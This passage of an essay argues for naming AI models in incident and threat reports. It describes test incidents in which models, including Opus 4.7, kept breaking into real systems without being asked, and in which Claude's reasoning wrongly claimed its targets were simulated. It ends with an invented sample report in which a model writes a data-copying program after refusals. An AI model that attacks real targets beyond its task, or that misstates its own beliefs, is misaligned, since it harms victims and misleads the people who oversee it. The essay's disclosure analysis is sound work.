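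Anthropic's report shows that a company can name its models quickly and correctly. Anthropic found the three incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and tried to reach the victims on 27 July, and published the report three days later. The model names in it have so far proved correct.

Anthropic has since revised its explanation of the incidents. In July, it judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models follow their developers' intentions. Claude had written in its reasoning that the targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. In follow-up experiments, stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was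 unambiguous. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) points out that Anthropic also missed a fourth incident, from January, until August.

According to The Decoder, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of incidents like these in depth. It also wants narrower initial investigations to give the public basic facts sooner. In such cases, the early report could name the model and give the test's settings, while the explanation of why the model behaved as it did could wait.

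### Is the case for naming stronger without a human attacker?

Several objections to naming are weaker when nobody ordered the attack. The company can't complain of being blamed for a customer's choices, because it chose to run the test and remove safeguards. Criminals can't sign up for an internal research model, so its name is of little use to copycats. There is also no human attacker whom the report could tip off.

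The name is also more informative when a model breaks into a company without being asked, because the attack is evidence of how that model behaves, which matters to everyone who uses it. When a criminal uses Claude to break into a bank, the attack reflects mostly what the criminal wanted. The exact version is especially important. In Anthropic's July incidents, Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the internal model stopped. A report that named only "Claude" would have hidden this difference, although Anthropic's later experiments suggest that the internal model may have stopped by luck.

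The main risk, as with ordinary misuse, is that companies will stop looking for such incidents. Anthropic found its first three by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and neither of the two victims it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. But staying silent is riskier for the company here than in ordinary misuse cases, because testers and victims have their own records. Hugging Face discovered its break-in itself, and the news site The Information first reported Meta's incident.

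Naming only the model can also draw attention away from whoever set up the test. AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled what its agents did, and Irregular's environments were involved in incidents at four AI companies. The case for naming is stronger in such incidents than in ordinary misuse, but it applies as much to the people in charge as to the model. Reports should therefore name the tester and the company responsible for the model, and list the safeguards that were switched off.

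### A model paragraph

Dubach sorts claims about the Hugging Face incident into four groups: confirmed, assessed (a named source's interpretation, with its evidence), unknown and corrected. The first three would work well in threat reports, and the fourth in later updates. The paragraph below uses these groups to apply the default rule to an invented attack. Two companies in it are also invented: Haldersby, a security firm, and Pellam AI, which makes a model called Tern.

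> The attacker used Tern 4.2, made by Pellam AI, to write the program that copied customer records from a European parcel company (confirmed). Haldersby recovered logs of 61 sessions from the attacker's server, and Pellam matched them to an account on its service. Haldersby has high confidence that it identified the model and version correctly. Tern refused 22 requests, including all requests for ransomware, but wrote the copying program after the attacker claimed to own the network. The logs do not show the attacker using AI to choose the victim. A settings file suggests that a second model, on the attacker's own computer, sorted the stolen records (assessed, moderate confidence). Haldersby could not identify that model (unknown). Haldersby notified Pellam on 3 March, sent it this paragraph, and published on 10 March. Pellam replied that it had closed the account on 4 March and that many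 honest customers also say they own the network they are testing. Haldersby has left out the successful prompts because they may still work. Haldersby sells network monitoring, uses Tern in one of its products, and has no investments in AI companies.

If the police had asked Haldersby to withhold the name, it could have written: "Haldersby has identified the model with high confidence and notified its provider. Haldersby is withholding the name until 1 June at the request of the police." If Amazon's FortiGate post had included two sentences like these, readers would have known whether Amazon had identified the two AI services and whether it had warned their providers.
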